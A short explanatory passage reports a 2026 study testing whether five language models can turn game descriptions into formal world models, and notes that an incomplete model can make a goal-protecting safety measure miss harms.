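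All these calculations need a model that includes the right people and options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal et al., 2026) tested whether language models can write one. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, turned descriptions of nine simple games into formal models of the players, states and actions. Of 135 results, 134 passed a strict check for internal consistency, but only 28 exactly matched the reference in a comparison that ignored names and looked three steps ahead. Some of the others may be acceptable descriptions at a different level of detail. But if a model of the building omits the guard's alarm, even a measure designed to protect other people's goals won't penalize the open door for disabling it.
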